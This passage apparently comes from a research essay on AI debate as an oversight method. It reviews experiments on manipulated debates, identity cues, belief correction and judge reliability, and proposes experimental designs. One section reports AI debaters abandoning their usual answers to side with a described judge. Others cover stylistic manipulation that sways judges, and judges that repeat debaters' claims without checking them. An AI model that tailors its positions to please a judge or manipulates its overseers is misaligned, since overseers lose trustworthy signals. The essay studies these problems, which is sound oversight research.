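Before showing the manipulated debates to people, Liu and colleagues screened them on six AI models. They kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way, and they regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge, and a typical attempt might do less. This selection is fairly realistic for concerns about trained debaters, because training also favours whatever wins. However, we can't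 use the AI verdicts to measure how easily style sways AI judges, because the researchers discarded the debates in which it swayed none of them.

People who noticed the manipulation may have resisted it. The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who read a manipulated debate. But the judges answered the question about bias after voting, so some may have called a side biased because they had voted against it. Nearly half the people who read an unmanipulated debate also reported noticing some bias.

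Speaking order seems to have mattered more than any of the techniques. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers balanced the order, so it didn't distort their main result. A researcher should therefore keep the order the same in both versions of a debate and vary it from one debate to the next.

### A version with identity cues

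None of the four techniques was designed to signal a political or social group. The genetic fallacy, one of the seven fallacies, came closest because it judges a claim by its origin. The model's instructions illustrate it with a proposal rejected because it came from a rival school. The study doesn't report a separate result for this fallacy.

A version of the experiment that tests identity cues could keep the two plans and the fixed statements for rebuttals. For the congestion charge, the content plan would list the traffic forecast, the money for buses, the electrician's costs and the effect on union halls. One style plan would call for neutral language, and another would add party labels, partisan markers and phrases like "people like us". The same model would write both versions from the same content plan, so no editor could damage an existing argument. The partisan version might still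 be angrier, and readers would need to check for that. The main disadvantage is that researchers would choose the cues, which may be stronger or weaker than the ones debaters use when they are trying to win.

The researcher should also measure the shift towards the side that sounds like the judge's own party. Liu and colleagues averaged over all their judges, which would hide a cue that attracts judges from one party and repels those from the other. Measuring this shift requires judges with a party affiliation, and only 35 of the 400 people who completed the detective study lived in the United States.

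A debate would qualify for the experiment if readers recognised the intended party and found the same claims in both versions, whether or not any judge changed its verdict. The researcher would also need more than four topics, because accuracy in the detective study ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another, and the effect of a cue may vary just as much. Estimating the effect within each party as precisely as the detective study estimated its overall effect would require roughly 370 Democrats and 370 Republicans.

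### Judges who start with the wrong belief

People who judge political debates often already have an opinion, unlike the detective-story judges, who had no reason to favour Fiona or the colonel before reading. Two experiments have tested whether a debate can correct a mistaken opinion.

Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges decided whether a factual claim was true, questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser over three rounds, and then decided again. The adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

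| Judges and format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Mainstream, single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical, single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper reports a benefit of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics because it compares accuracy after a debate with accuracy after talking to the adviser. Talking to the adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

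The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general views can't have hurt their accuracy much on these claims. One claim was that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones, which a sceptic might accept. Two groups can also be equally accurate while making opposite mistakes. To find out whether debate brought the two groups closer together, we would need to know how many people in each group called each claim true.

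The researchers also tested AI judges, and used only AI judges for a set of climate claims. On the COVID-19 claims, simulated judges based on the human participants were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. That may be good news for supervising AI, but it is another sign that simulated judges can't replace people in a test of human bias, because they outperformed the people they were meant to imitate.

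Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about. They first asked judges about a general belief, such as whether supersonic aircraft had ever existed, and arranged for about half the judges in each group to be wrong about it. Each judge then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again.

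Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard a single adviser. The 16-point rise probably exaggerates the benefit, because the debate group started below 50% and its accuracy would have tended to rise even if everyone had just guessed again. At the end, the two groups differed by about nine points. Another group read debates before discussing them with other people, and its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the reading. That rise was not significant after a correction for multiple tests, but it makes a real benefit more likely.

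The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues gave models a true or false general belief in their instructions, debate improved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made no significant difference to three other commercial models.

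The accuracy of one of those three, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was given a false belief. The model may have been following its instructions about what to believe rather than being stubborn. The result is therefore weak evidence about how an AI judge would treat an opinion it had picked up in training, and newer models may behave differently.

### What an answer key makes possible

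Every question in these experiments had a right answer, so the researchers could tell whether a change was an improvement. Suppose debater A claims that a similar charge cut traffic in another city. Suppose also that 80% of Democratic judges and 40% of Republican judges accept this claim when they read the original transcript, but 75% and 60% accept it when they read a cleaned one. The gap between the parties would shrink from 40 points to 15.

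If the claim is true, average accuracy has risen from 60% to 67.5%, and cleaning helped. If it is false, accuracy has fallen from 40% to 32.5%, and the two parties have moved closer together by making the same mistake. The votes are identical in both cases, so when the question is whether the charge is fair, a researcher can't tell which case applies, because there is no answer to look up.

With an answer key, researchers can also tell whether judges who changed their minds moved toward the right answer or away from it. In the COVID-19 study, Rahman and colleagues found that mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with the adviser. On a value question, they could only have counted how many judges switched sides.

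A researcher could therefore first try removing identity cues from debates about checkable political claims, and see whether judges from both parties become more accurate. If they don't, that would be a strong warning. Even if they do, the result would be only mildly reassuring about value questions, because judges who give up their party's view of a traffic figure may still follow the party on fairness.

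### Debaters who choose the judge's side

Researchers can study what debaters do to win even when a question has no right answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) showed that models tend to pick the side that suits the judge. To establish which side each model would otherwise take, they put 300 moral dilemmas and opinion questions to four models, asking each question five times and then in different words. They kept the 145 on which all four models gave consistent answers.

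If a model put duty above revenge, for instance, the researchers described the judge as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. They also asked each model to choose a side without describing the judge. Models abandoned their usual answer far more often when they had read a description, whether they were debating or advising alone.

The comparison without a description shows that being asked to debate was not enough to make the models switch, but not that they switched because of the judge's opinions. Every description clashed with the model's usual answer and there were only two sides, so any switch counted as a move towards the judge, even if the extra text had only made the model's answers less stable. Including some judges who agreed with the model would have helped, because a model that adapts its answer to the judge should then keep its usual one.

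The results also don't show that choosing the judge's side wins debates, because only the debaters saw the description. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to stay objective. Models won more often when they argued for their usual answer, so switching sides could have lost them votes.

If the researcher assigns the sides, a debater can adapt only its arguments and wording. A simple extension would be to assign A the case for the congestion charge, describe the judge as a Democrat in half the debates and as a Republican in the rest, and count the identity cues in A's turns. If A quotes more Republicans and says "commuters like us" more often to the Republican judge, that would be direct evidence that debaters tailor identity cues to the judge.

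### When a verdict does not change

If a researcher removes the identity cues and nearly every verdict stays the same, the judge may have been relying on something else that didn't change, such as the speaking order or its own opinion of the question. Unchanged verdicts therefore don't show that the judge decided on the content.

In 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the judge picked the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeats, depending on the format, even though different models were arguing each time. Some of the dilemmas probably had an obvious answer that good arguments would support every time, but Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior opinions also played a large part. A judge that relied heavily on its prior opinions would give a cleaned transcript the same verdict as the original, however biased the judge was.

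In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a much larger cut, removing the rebuttals from debates. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and both then gave rebuttals. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct, both with and without the rebuttals. The two verdicts matched in 94% to 99% of cases for the three pairings of debater and judge where debate improved accuracy, and in 93.6% and 86.6% of cases for the other two.

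Agreement was still 96% here after a whole round of argument was removed. The same figure after removing party names would therefore not be enough to show that the judge is impartial.

The three judges did change some verdicts in a format without a critic. Their verdicts before and after the first model argued for its own solution agreed only 65% to 88% of the time, though for one judge the solution itself sometimes differed too. The rebuttals probably changed little because the critic's opening had already made the useful points. So an edit may leave a verdict unchanged because it removed nothing the judge still needed.

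High agreement also doesn't show whether a judge checked the arguments or deferred to the debaters. Elasky and colleagues had another AI model review samples of the judges' reasoning. When Qwen3.5-35B judged a debate correctly, it had checked the solution for itself at least 97% of the time. gpt-oss-20B had done so only 31% of the time with rebuttals and 16% without, and it often just repeated the debaters' claims. Yet removing the rebuttals left similar shares of their verdicts unchanged, 96% for Qwen and 94% for gpt-oss.

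These tasks all had checkable answers. In a political debate, rebuttals might matter more, or the judge's existing opinion might.

The researcher can fix this by including an edit that should change some verdicts. In the congestion charge debate, the researcher could cut A's traffic forecast from 15% to 1% wherever it appears and change nothing else. This would make A's case much weaker, with almost no risk of a rewrite artefact. Here are invented results for two AI judges that each read many debates edited this way.

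| Edit | Verdicts changed by judge X | Verdicts changed by judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same transcript judged again) | 6% | 6% |
| Identity cues removed | 7% | 7% |
| One side's main evidence weakened | 30% | 7% |

Judge X responds to evidence and barely reacts to the cues. Judge Y barely reacts to either, so its steady verdicts don't show that it ignores identity. The weakened evidence must be something the judge can't recover from the rest of the debate. Deleting B's figure of $2,000 a year would be a poor choice, because the judge can estimate it from the $9 daily charge.

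With human judges, the researcher would give the weakened transcript to a separate group from each party. If 70% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans still choose A when the forecast is only 1%, the size of the traffic benefit probably did not decide their votes. They may care more about buses or fairness, so it would be worth weakening those arguments too before concluding that the content makes no difference.

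A simpler check is to give some judges only the question and the two positions, without the debate. If an AI judge almost always picks the same side as it does after reading the full transcript, the debate probably has little effect on its verdict, and removing a few phrases is unlikely to have more.
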